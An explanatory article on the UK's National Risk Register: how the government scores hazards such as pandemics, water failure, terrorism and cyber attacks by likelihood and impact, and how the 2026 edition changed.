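# National risk registers: how governments compare hazards by likelihood and impact

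## What is a national risk register, and who uses it?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The government rates pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks, power failures and outbreaks of animal disease on the same two scales. Several countries keep such a list. The United Kingdom has published its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2008, most recently on 14 July 2026.

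### Why a government compares unlike hazards

A river flood and a cyber attack have very different causes but many of the same effects. Either can cut the power to a hospital or leave a town without drinking water, and the response to both relies on the same ambulance crews, council officials and emergency stores. A government that planned for every hazard separately would pay for the same generators several times and be unprepared for an emergency that nobody had thought of.

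The UK plans largely for what it calls common consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and the loss of essential services. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions national stockpiles and expert response teams as capabilities that can be used in any emergency.

Putting all the hazards on one list helps planners decide which to attend to first. It also gives them a sample of bad events wide enough that plans made for those events should cover many others. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes its list as a representative range of risks, not a complete one. A hazard's absence from the list therefore matters less if it would do the same kinds of harm as the listed ones. For example, plans for influenza would at least partly cover a new disease that fills the same hospital beds, but an emergency that calls for something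 no listed scenario calls for could be missing from the plans too.

### The basic terms

In a register, a risk is a type of emergency written up as a scenario, such as a pandemic caused by an unknown germ. Its likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. Its impact is how much harm it would do to people, services, the economy and other things of value. The UK scores each from 1 to 5. In the 2026 edition of its register, the pandemic scores 4 for likelihood, meaning a chance of 5–25%, and 5 for impact, labelled catastrophic. These two scores determine the pandemic's cell in the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

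Pandemics can be mild or ruinous, so a register has to score one particular version. The UK scores the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 scenario for a pandemic, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The published definition has no numerical cut-off for what counts as plausible. The choice of scenario affects both the likelihood and impact scores, because a harsher scenario would generally be less likely and do more damage.

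Malicious risks come from actors who intend harm, such as terrorists and hostile states, while non-malicious risks come from accidents or nature. The UK judges the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all others over five.

An acute risk is a discrete, time-limited event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a flood. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The NRR covers only acute risks. Since July 2025, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) has separately covered the 26 chronic risks that the government has identified, including AI.

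### The classified assessment and the public register

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Central departments and local emergency planners work from the NSRA. Since 2023, the NRR has followed the NSRA's structure and method.

The UK government said in the 2023 edition that it had left out highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases, for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. That is probably true of the text, but the published matrix leaves out more. For the most sensitive risks, officials plot a group of related scenarios as a single point, at the average of their scores. "Cyber attacks on infrastructure" is one point on the 2023 grid, although the same edition has separate pages for cyber attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear and fuel systems. Readers cannot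 work out the individual scores from the average, because a group plotted at 4 might consist entirely of 4s, or of 3s and 5s.

The 2023 edition of the UK register describes some risks, including a conventional military attack on the UK mainland, without placing them on the grid. In the guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government says it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas to do with conflict and global instability, though the register includes a range of related scenarios.

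Outsiders can only guess how much larger the classified list is. A witness told a UK House of Lords committee that the NSRA completed at the end of 2019 covered around 130 risks, the overwhelming majority of which would appear in both the classified and public versions. That total cannot be compared directly with the 89 risks in the 2023 register, because the 2019 assessment included serious and organised crime, which the government has since reclassified as a chronic risk.

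### Who compiles it, who owns the risks and who reads it

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other government departments, compiles the register. Its emergency planning team was long known as the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split the team into a Resilience Directorate and a separate unit for COBR, the government's crisis-response machinery. In its *Module 1 report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry saw no substantive difference between the old arrangement and the new.

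The Cabinet Office leaves most of the scoring to each risk's owner, usually a government department, which estimates how likely the scenario is and what harm it would do. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, leads on human infectious disease. Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and other parts of government then challenge the owner's estimates. Under this system, the people who hold the data do the scoring, but departments also grade dangers they are responsible for controlling, so the panels are an important check.

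Planners in central government are the first readers. The most important readers outside Whitehall are the local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. Each forum prepares for emergencies in one area, usually a police force area. England has 38 forums and Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. The forums see both the classified and public assessments, and they use the national picture to write Community Risk Registers for their own areas. Cumbria's forum emphasises fuel deliveries to remote villages and the loss of satellite navigation, while Lincolnshire's is concerned about surges from the North Sea.

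The forums are weaker than this description may suggest. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that, before the pandemic, directors of public health did not routinely sit on the forums because nobody invited them. The government department that supported the forums in England also did not ensure that local responders carried out their legal duties. In November 2026, a House of Lords committee recommended giving the forums a statutory footing, clear responsibilities and sustainable funding, according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

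Companies that run power, water and other infrastructure are a third audience, and charities and faith groups are a fourth. The 2026 guide suggests that operators check critical sites have working backup generators, and that businesses find out the least water they could manage with. It also suggests that voluntary groups could help with a vaccine rollout or provide practical care for patients. These are examples of good practice and are not legally binding.

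Other public bodies use the register's method as well as its findings. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which is responsible for protecting against infectious disease and other health threats, develops its own reasonable worst-case scenarios in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025).

The register is no longer meant for the public, though it once was. When the Cabinet Office announced the first *National Risk Register* in 2008, it said it wanted to encourage individuals as well as organisations to think about their own preparedness. By 2023 the government said it had not written the register for the general public, and it now directs households to a separate website, GOV.UK/Prepare.

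### From the 2004 Act to the 2026 edition

The register's legal origin is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency and sets out the duties of the organisations that must prepare for one. Local planners were already publishing Community Risk Registers when the first national edition came out. That edition says the Act drove the work and that the national register complements the local ones, in a passage the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) quoted in *UK National Risk Register*.

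The UK government kept its national risk assessment confidential until 2008, according to the trade magazine StrategicRisk. It promised to publish a register in that year's National Security Strategy, and the Cabinet Office released it on 8 August. An influenza pandemic had the highest impact of any risk in the register.

Revised editions followed, and the last one before the current format appeared in 2020. Covid-19 then brought the system under scrutiny. In December 2021 the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee called the system deficient and too inflexible. It also urged ministers not to default to secrecy when assessing risks, as set out in the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The government was by then reviewing its methods, with outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering. In autumn 2022 it finished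 a new classified assessment, which used about 25,000 pieces of data.

The August 2023 edition came out of that review. It was the first to match the classified assessment in structure and content, and the government declassified more for it than ever before. It also dropped chronic risks and lengthened the period for judging non-malicious risks to five years, on the grounds that officials could assess these confidently over a longer time.

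Up to this point the government had reassessed its risks in periodic rounds. With the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), published in January of that year, it moved to what it calls a dynamic process, in which officials update a risk whenever evidence or events warrant it. The first wave was modest. Of the eleven changes listed, only three moved a score:

- disruption to global oil trade routes went from 2 to 3 for likelihood
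- conventional attacks on infrastructure went from 4 to 3 for likelihood
- a major outbreak of African swine fever went from 2 to 3 for impact.

Continuous updating keeps the register more current but makes its risks somewhat harder to compare. Scores on the same grid no longer all date from the same round of assessment, so two neighbouring risks may rest on evidence of different ages.

In the edition of 14 July 2026, the government added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now depends less on Russian gas. The additions include interference in the democratic process (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, 2026) and cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems. These changes raised the total from 89 to 95, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Linked scenarios cover variants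 of one risk that differ enough to need their own plans, such as coastal, river and surface-water flooding. On the same day, ministers opened a consultation on the 2004 Act, which they believe is broadly fit for purpose.

### What a register is not

The Cabinet Office describes the NRR as a planning tool for professionals and says it is not intended as a prediction of future events. The reasonable worst case is by design worse than what officials expect to happen. The 5–25% for a pandemic is the chance of one as severe as the scenario describes, and doesn't include milder pandemics. The entry therefore doesn't mean that officials expect half the country to fall ill, and a pandemic that infected a tenth of the population would not show that the entry was wrong.

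Likelihood and impact together describe how bad a problem is, but not how far it could be reduced or at what cost, so a high place on the matrix doesn't mean that money spent there would do the most good. Suppose £10 million would halve the harm from one risk, while no affordable measure would do much about another. The case for spending on the first is much stronger, even if both are in the same cell of the matrix. The NRR does describe the capabilities responders would need in each emergency, but not their costs or expected benefits. A treasury official choosing between flood walls and vaccine stocks would have to get those estimates elsewhere.

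## How is a hazard given a place on the UK matrix?

A department proposes a risk, and a cross-government group considers whether it belongs in the classified assessment. The risk's owner then writes a scenario and scores it, experts challenge the scores, and the Cabinet Office plots the result. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* outlines this procedure. Much of the detail is public only for earlier rounds, through classified papers that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released. The entry rules described here come from the method for the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* and may have changed since.

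### Getting onto the list

Departments put forward only the most serious risks from their own, longer registers. In 2019 a department that wanted to add a risk had to explain why and cite its original sources. The reason might be a lesson from a real emergency, new research, or a change in circumstances, such as an attacker gaining a new capability.

The risk then had to pass four tests:

- It had to meet the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, or pose some other serious threat to national security.
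- It had to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable, would do instead.
- It had to be capable of considerable harm. A risk that scored zero in several categories of impact was unlikely to qualify.
- It had to add something to the scenarios already on the list.

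The likelihood test is very permissive. In 2016 the Cabinet Office asked for a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, practically the same threshold over a longer period. That chance, 0.005%, is one-fortieth of the upper limit of today's lowest likelihood band.

The last test probably shapes the list more than the others do. For example, officials used one scenario for an explosive attack on a crowded place because separate entries for a shopping centre and a busy street would have given planners the same information. They also avoided categories such as "terrorism", which are too broad to score.

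How finely officials divide a category of hazard affects where each part is placed on the matrix. The Cabinet Office acknowledged this in 2019, when it had a single entry for animal disease, with foot and mouth as the scenario. It noted that an outbreak of that one disease might be unlikely, but that the chance of some exotic animal disease arriving was much higher. By 2022 there were four animal disease scenarios. If four diseases each had an independent 10% chance of breaking out, each would score 4 for likelihood. The chance of at least one outbreak would be 34%, which would score 5, but the matrix does not show this combined chance.

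The Risk Assessment Steering Group, chaired in 2019 by the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, discussed proposals for new risks. Its members included the departments that owned risks, the intelligence assessors and the devolved administrations. They asked whether each proposed scenario had consequences that no other risk covered, and whether it was much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. Before a scenario entered the assessment, they also considered where it would probably fall on the matrix and what that would mean for planning.

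Proposals that fell short went onto a list of risks under review. In 2019 that list included an animal disease that people could catch and that insects or similar carriers could spread. The environment department was still developing a scenario for it.

A new risk can be in the classified assessment for some time before it is made public. Officials added a cyber attack on police systems to the classified version before it was in the public one. It appeared in the public register of July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

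### Writing the reasonable worst case

Once a risk is on the list, its owner has to define a specific scenario for it. Under the 2019 method, the scenario had to be challenging yet plausible, and the owner had to support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent. The Cabinet Office asked every owner for a reasonable worst case so that it wouldn't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

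The scenario has to be specific enough to score. The 2016 method gave the example of a flood that affects up to 360,000 properties and lasts up to 14 days. From details like these, an owner can estimate how many people would need shelter and which services would fail.

Because there is no numerical cut-off for plausibility, officials often have to rely on precedent to decide how bad the reasonable worst case should be. For pandemic influenza in the 2019 assessment, they used a scenario similar to the 1918 pandemic. The Cabinet Office warned that the likelihood of a milder pandemic was higher than the figure it quoted, and that a significantly worse one was possible.

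Officials have tried two ways of showing more of that range. In 2016 each risk had an upper range, more harmful but less likely than the main scenario, and a lower range, milder but more likely. After Covid-19 the government began using several full scenarios for some risks, according to the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023).

Owners must also decide how well the response works, which can matter as much as the hazard itself. In the unmitigated 2022 pandemic scenario, neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour reduce transmission. In the scenario next to it, an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, containment largely works. Up to ten infected people reach the UK with a disease that kills a quarter of those who catch it. Officials trace up to 200,000 contacts, and the outbreak ends with no more than 2,000 cases. If containment failed,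 the event would belong under the pandemic entry or become a large epidemic.

Both assumptions make sense for planning, since the outbreak scenario helps officials work out what containment requires and the pandemic scenario shows what they would face without it. But the two impact scores aren't fully comparable, because only the outbreak score assumes a successful response. The Cabinet Office knew of this difficulty and, when it commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), asked how to keep scenarios consistent across very different risks and whether to present them both before and after mitigation.

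### Estimating likelihood

The 2023 register has these bands for the chance of a scenario within its assessment period of two or five years, with the terms that intelligence analysts use for the same probabilities:

| Score | Chance in the period | Intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
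| 5 | Over 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

The boundaries between likelihood bands rise by a factor of five, so a risk that scores one point higher is about five times as likely. The government says the top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely.

Departments use historical data, models and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of floods, accidents and other non-malicious risks. They must convert annual probabilities to five-year ones. If a scenario has a chance *p* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A hypothetical flood with a 1% annual chance has a 4.9% chance over five years and scores 3. If a new model raised the annual chance to 1.1%, the five-year chance would be 5.4% and the score would be 4.

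Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers change their plans and learn from failure. For malicious risks, assessors therefore consider three things:

- whether anyone intends to carry out the attack
- whether they have the capability
- how vulnerable the target is.

They combine these judgements into a single percentage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which gives no formula for doing so.

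Intelligence bodies have done much of this scoring. In 2016 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre was responsible for agreeing the intent and capability scores for terrorist threats, and a separate centre did the same for cyber attacks. The government's centre for protecting infrastructure usually agreed the vulnerability scores. At that time officials described the result as "plausibility" rather than probability, and kept it separate from the percentages they used for natural hazards and accidents.

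The 2019 assessment was the first to compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly. The Cabinet Office immediately reported that the intelligence method tended to place malicious risks further to the right of the matrix, meaning more likely, although confidence in those estimates was typically lower. A terrorist attack might therefore appear to the right of a flood partly because of how analysts assess terrorism.

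The three lowest bands in the table all share the intelligence term "remote chance", so an analyst who knows only that an attack is a remote chance can't tell whether to score it 1, 2 or 3. To place it, the analyst needs a more precise estimate of its probability.

### Scoring the impact

Officials assess the harm in seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injury and illness, evacuation and the need for shelter
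- behaviour, meaning changes in what people do and the level of public outrage
- essential services, such as health care, transport, education, food, water, energy and finance
- the economy, including lost working hours
- the environment
- security, including the strain on police, armed forces, borders and the criminal justice system
- international effects, such as damage to the UK's foreign relations, breaches of international law and displacement of people.

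The scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, even when the emergency happens abroad. Departments also describe how the scenario would affect vulnerable people, in words rather than as a score.

Most dimensions contain several indicators. In 2019 each owner entered the expected effects for each indicator in a spreadsheet from the Cabinet Office. An assessment tool converted the entries into scores from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Judging by the maximum points available, the number of indicators fell from 49 in 2019 to 29 in 2022, and the number covering essential services fell from 25 to 9. After Covid-19 the government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services and revised the one for disruption to education and children's services.

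The government has published thresholds for three of the indicators. The UK government printed these in 2023:

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

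Two of the casualty bands overlap as printed. The first band was probably meant to end at 16, because every other casualty limit is double the corresponding limit for deaths.

Each extra point means about five times as many deaths but ten times the financial loss, so the loss per death that earns the same score rises as disasters get bigger. Nine deaths and a loss of £10 million both score 2, which equates to roughly £1 million a death. At the bottom of the top band, 1,001 deaths score the same as a loss of £10 billion, or roughly £10 million a death. Probably no one intended this as a valuation of life, but it affects whether deaths or costs set the higher score.

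### From seven scores to one

The matrix has room for only one impact score, so officials have to reduce the seven to one. In the 2023 register the government says only that it combines them. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The choice of rule can reverse the order of two risks, as these invented scores show:

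| Dimension | Ferry disaster | Long national strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 5 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| Essential services | 1 | 3 |
| Economy | 1 | 3 |
| Environment | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 3 |
| International | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.6** | **2.6** |
| **Maximum** | **5** | **3** |

Averaging the impact scores ranks the strike above the ferry disaster because the strike does moderate harm on many dimensions, but an average can hide a catastrophe that falls mainly on one. Using only the highest score ranks the ferry disaster first because of its death toll, but ignores harm on every other dimension.

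The released assessments suggest that officials did something in between, at least until 2022. They seem to have scored each dimension by its highest indicator. The 2019 risk summaries have a column for the highest score in each dimension and a separate one for "breadth", which counts points across all of that dimension's indicators. In 2022 the emerging disease outbreak scored 5 for essential services with only 17 of the 45 available points, so the score could not have been an average of the indicators.

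A hazard's overall impact score could be lower than its highest score on a single dimension. In 2022, the outbreak scored 5 for both essential services and the economy, but 4 overall. In 2019, the Cabinet Office gave an emerging disease 4 out of 5 for economic harm and 3 overall.

An ordinary average doesn't fit either. The outbreak's seven scores in 2022 average 3.1, which would round to 3, but its final score was 4. The pandemic's final score that year was 5 despite a 0 for the environment, and seven scores that include a zero can't average more than 4.3, which would round to 4. Taking the middle of the seven scores would fit both cases, and so would always rounding the average up or setting bands for the total points. Two examples aren't enough to choose between these methods.

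The 2026 wording might describe a new rule or loosely describe the old one. If officials have switched to a strict maximum, some risks will have moved up the matrix without becoming more dangerous. In 2019 the Cabinet Office said that changes in method had also shifted the positions of storms, snow, animal disease and pandemic influenza.

### Expert challenge

Panels of specialists review the owners' work. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out where the estimates are uncertain, and help to resolve inconsistencies in how different owners have scored impact. In 2019 some panels covered subjects such as cyber attacks and natural hazards, and others covered types of harm, such as human welfare and essential services. The panels on types of harm are particularly useful for comparing hazards. A panel on essential services can compare hospital disruption in a flood, a strike and a cyber attack,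 and notice if one department has scored similar disruption higher than another.

For the 2022 assessment, the government also set up a group to examine how the scenarios would affect vulnerable people. The government says in its guide to the 2026 edition that the range of perspectives on the panels helps to avoid groupthink.

Under the arrangement the Cabinet Office set out in 2016, the panels could only make recommendations to the risk's owner. The owner could reject them but had to give a clear reason, and the Cabinet Office followed up on the outcome. An owner could therefore keep a score that the specialists disliked. It is hard to judge from outside how often this happened, because the published registers contain only the final scores.

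### Plotting the score and its uncertainty

The Cabinet Office then plots the likelihood and impact scores on the matrix. Both scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. This allows a local accident and a national catastrophe to fit on one page, but it also makes the differences between hazards look much smaller than they are.

Officials rate their confidence in the likelihood and impact scores. The rating depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside events that could change the scores. For example, the Cabinet Office recorded low confidence in its 2019 assessment of emerging infectious disease, because nobody knew how often a new infection would gain the ability to spread between people.

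Intelligence analysts also separate how likely something is from how sure they are. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025) has one framework for probability and another for analytical confidence. The distinction matters because two risks could both have an estimated likelihood of 3%, one based on a century of records and the other on a few fragments of intelligence.

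On each risk's page in the 2023 register, lines extend from the plotted dot to show the uncertainty in the assessment. They apply to the scores for the chosen scenario and don't cover every form the emergency could take. The combined matrix, where readers compare risks, has only numbers in cells, so readers have to return to the separate pages to see whether two neighbouring risks might belong in the opposite order.

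In the 2019 method, officials could divide the matrix into coloured zones and use them to judge whether a risk probably needed its own plan or whether generic planning would cover it. But the Cabinet Office warned readers not to decide what to do about a risk from its position or colour alone.

### The pandemic, step by step

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) owns the pandemic risk. Before Covid-19, the scenario was an influenza pandemic. Officials have since replaced influenza with an unspecified new pathogen. In the register's online entry, the Cabinet Office describes an unmitigated respiratory pandemic whose emergency stage lasts at least nine months.

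The death toll comes from a short calculation. The figures are those of the 2022 assessment, which the government used for the 2023 register, with a UK population of about 67 million:

- 67 million people × 50% falling ill = 33.5 million cases
- 33.5 million cases × 4% needing hospital care = 1.34 million hospital patients
- 33.5 million cases × 2.5% dying = about 840,000 deaths.

The 2.5% applies only to people who fall ill, so it excludes those infected without symptoms. About one in 80 of the whole population would die.

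The government replaced influenza with a generic disease after Covid-19, but this hardly changed these numbers. In 2019 the Cabinet Office planned for 32.8 million casualties and 820,000 deaths from influenza, also a 2.5% fatality rate. The 2016 figure was up to 750,000 deaths with half the population ill, which fits the same rate in a population of 60 million. The rise in the planning figure for deaths since 2019 reflects little more than a larger population.

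For impact, 840,000 deaths is far above the 1,000 needed for a 5 on the deaths indicator. The 2022 assessors also gave the pandemic a 5 for behaviour, the economy, security and international effects, and its final impact score was 5, or catastrophic.

The pandemic's likelihood of 5–25% over five years is equivalent to about 1% to 5.6% a year if the chance is the same every year, or between one such pandemic a century and one every 18 years. The likelihood score rose between 2019 and 2022, but the longer assessment period could account for some of the rise, because a constant 2% annual chance comes to 4% over two years and nearly 10% over five.

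The 2025 register kept these numbers. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* quotes its figures of 50% of people falling ill, 1.34 million hospital admissions and 840,000 deaths. The UK government's guide to the 2026 edition keeps both scores and the assumption that up to half the population falls ill, though it adds that the true share could be higher or lower. It gives neither a fatality rate nor a number of deaths. We can't tell from the unchanged impact score whether the 2.5% fatality rate still applies, because with half the country ill, even a rate a hundred times lower would mean more than 8,000 deaths, which also scores 5 for deaths.

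## What does the UK comparison show in 2026?

In the July 2026 edition of the UK register, officials moved the loss of drinking water into the top cell of the matrix, which had previously held only a pandemic. Both risks have a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance over five years, and no other catastrophic risk is as likely. According to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, they are the two most severe risks facing the country.

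### Nine hazards side by side

In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government places these nine hazards as follows. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Risk | Scenario | Period | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | An unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill | 5 years | 5–25% | 5, catastrophic |
| Loss of drinking water | Water infrastructure fails and a large population loses its supply | 5 years | 5–25% | 5, catastrophic |
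| National power outage | The whole grid fails without warning | 5 years | Low (under 5%) | 5, catastrophic |
| Large CBRN attack | The largest of three sizes of attack | 2 years | Lower still (under 1%) | 5, catastrophic |
| Terrorism in public places | Attackers use vehicles, knives, explosives or fire | 2 years | Over 25% | 4, significant |
| Flooding | A river, coastal or surface-water flood; the river flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area | 5 years | 1–5% for each type | 4, significant |
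| Heatwave | Extreme heat strains health care, water, energy and transport | 5 years | 1–5% | 4, significant |
| Severe space weather | A solar storm disrupts satellites and other technology | 5 years | 5–25% | 4, significant |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure | Attackers steal or destroy data, or disable the systems that run a service | 2 years | 5–25% | 3, moderate |

The heatwave has a lower likelihood rating than the severe solar storm, even though hot summers are much more common than such storms. The heatwave in the register must therefore be far worse than an ordinary hot spell. It stayed in the same cell as in 2025, although summer 2025 was the UK's warmest on record and temperatures broke records again in May and June 2026.

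The rating for a CBRN attack depends heavily on which scenario the government assesses. It gives a small attack a 5–25% chance and a limited impact, and a medium one a 1–5% chance and a significant impact. It rates a large attack as catastrophic but the least likely of the three. If the register had a single entry for CBRN attacks, officials could justify any of these ratings.

### Why a pandemic and a water failure share a cell

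A pandemic is catastrophic on almost every measure the government uses. Water failure has the same score mainly because of its effects on essential services. Hospitals, schools and care homes would struggle without water, though some might stay open with tankers or bottled supplies. Losing wastewater services would also immediately endanger public health.

Water companies routinely deal with small interruptions, but the government thinks an outage could overwhelm the standard response if it affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks or months. Officials might then consider moving people to areas that still had water.

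The government now describes impact as driven by the most severe consequences, so a risk can score 5 with far fewer deaths than a pandemic. Sharing a cell doesn't mean officials expect the two emergencies to be equally bad.

A national power outage would also cut off water, along with sewage, fuel deliveries and communications, so it scores 5 as well. It ranks lower because officials consider the electricity network highly resilient and a total failure very unlikely. Water supplies can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as accidental damage.

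The likelihood of a pandemic is less settled than its place on the matrix suggests. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the next five years, as the register does. According to *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026), the agency put the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, one band higher than the register's figure.

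Both figures could be right if UKHSA was counting milder pandemics, which are more common. If it meant an equally severe one, two parts of the same government disagree, and UKHSA's figure would move the pandemic one cell to the right, making it the only risk at the top again.

### Why terrorism is likelier but does less harm

Attacking a crowd with a knife or a vehicle takes little money, skill or equipment, which is probably the main reason for the high likelihood score. Recent attacks also support the score. The UK government cites those at London Bridge in 2017, at a Manchester synagogue in 2025 and in Golders Green in 2026.

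The gap in likelihood between terrorism and a pandemic is wider than their adjacent columns suggest, because the government assesses terrorism over only two years and a pandemic over five. If the danger stayed constant, a 25% chance over two years would be a 51% chance over five.

Such an attack does terrible but mostly local harm. People are killed, injured or traumatized, and police may close roads or stations for a long time while they investigate. But the rest of the country still has water and electricity, and most hospitals continue as normal.

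A score of 4 is still high. On the published scale it means 201 to 1,000 deaths, far more than at London Bridge. Either officials have a much deadlier attack in mind, or another kind of harm, such as public outrage, accounts for the score. Terrorism in public places scored only 3 in 2025. The government says further evidence on impact and likelihood has strengthened several of its terrorism and state-threat assessments, but its guide doesn't explain this rise.

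### What the government added

The Cabinet Office announced seven new risks in July 2026. The additions that it and the guide describe are:

- **A cyber attack on data infrastructure.** Attackers break into one or more data centres where companies rent space for their computers. Recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years.
- **A cyber attack on water infrastructure.** Destructive software leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems. Recovery could take several months.
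- **A cyber attack on police systems.** Officers lose access to intelligence, and investigations and prosecutions are compromised. The worst effects last days, but disruption could continue for months.
- **Disruption of data infrastructure**, which officials list with accidents and system failures.
- **Digital resilience failure**, a widespread breakdown of the technology that other services rely on.
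- **Interference in the democratic process**, including attacks on election systems, harassment of candidates or voters, and leaks of hacked information.
- **Serious disruption to the criminal justice system.**
- **Accidental damage to the national gas transmission network.**

That makes eight new risks, but the total rose from 89 to 95 and the Cabinet Office mentioned only one removal, which fits seven additions. Officials may have treated one of the eight as replacing an older entry, or dropped a second risk without announcing it.

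Most of the additions concern technology, and several follow real events. The entry on digital resilience failure draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The entry on water follows reported cyber attacks on that sector. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to rapid advances in AI. It added democratic interference a week after ministers announced a cap on overseas political donations and tougher checks on donations from companies.

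All three new cyber attack risks are scored at 5–25% likelihood and moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cyber attacks on infrastructure as a group have the same scores. Officials have published group averages for sensitive risks before, so the three scores may match only because they are a shared average. A water company can't tell from them whether officials think an attack on its systems would be worse than one on a data centre.

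Digital resilience failure has its own point on the matrix, at a 5–25% likelihood and a significant impact. Infosecurity Magazine gives a very wide uncertainty range around that point, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, which covers nine of the 25 cells. A digital failure would be a worse risk than a pandemic at the top of both ranges, and in the same cell as a regional power cut at the bottom.

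### Why risks move between editions

A risk can move because the world has changed, because officials have learned more about it, or because they have rewritten the scenario. Only a change in the world means the country is in more or less danger than before.

The removal of Russian gas supplies from the register clearly reflects a change in the world, since the UK now depends on them less. But not every real change shows up on the matrix. In a progress report on its resilience plan, the UK government (2026) described a year of new conflict in the Middle East, more hostile Russian activity short of open war, and several major cyber attacks. Yet cyber attacks on infrastructure stayed in the same cell between the 2025 and 2026 editions. One reason may be that each likelihood band is so wide that a risk could become two or three times as likely without leaving it.

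Water failure is the best example of a score that changed because the evidence changed. The UK government's 2025 matrix gave it an impact score of 1, or minor. Eighteen months later it scored 5, because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. The danger was probably already there in 2025, but anyone who used that year's matrix to set priorities would have put water failure close to the bottom.

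The likelihood of water failure went up too, from no more than 5% to 5–25%. The government's guide explains only the rise in impact.

New evidence can also leave a score unchanged. In April 2025 a voltage surge set off a chain of failures that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal. The UK government says the 2026 edition reflects lessons from the blackout, but a national power outage was already rated catastrophic, and officials still describe it as a low-likelihood risk.

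At least eight of the risks plotted in both editions rose in impact, including earthquakes and a ship blocking a major port, and none fell. Likelihood scores moved in both directions. Events can't easily explain the rise in impact scores, since Britain's earthquakes can't have become more dangerous in eighteen months. Better analysis might explain all eight increases, but a switch to using only the highest of the seven impact scores would produce the same one-way movement. If officials made that switch, it may also account for some of the rise in water's score.

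The third cause, a rewritten scenario, is the easiest to mistake for a change in the world. In the 2025 edition, the government listed updated scenarios separately from changed scores, so readers could see when the description of an emergency had changed but its position had not. It rewrote four scenarios, including cyber attacks on health care and on transport, without reporting a new score for any of them.

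The change in the cyber scores between the 2020 and 2023 editions is harder to interpret. The estimated cost of a serious incident rose from tens of millions of pounds to billions, according to Trend Micro's *A new government risk report hastens the need for proactive cyber resilience*. Trend Micro, which sells security software, took the rise as a reason for companies to improve their defences.

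But that is roughly a hundredfold increase in three years. Attacks became more common and more damaging over that time, though probably not by nearly that much. The government had also changed which attacks it estimated the cost of. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the classified assessment, and it had separate worst cases for attacks on several essential industries. One, The Record reported, was an attack that brought down the entire national electricity network. An emergency of that size would cost billions regardless of how often attacks happened.

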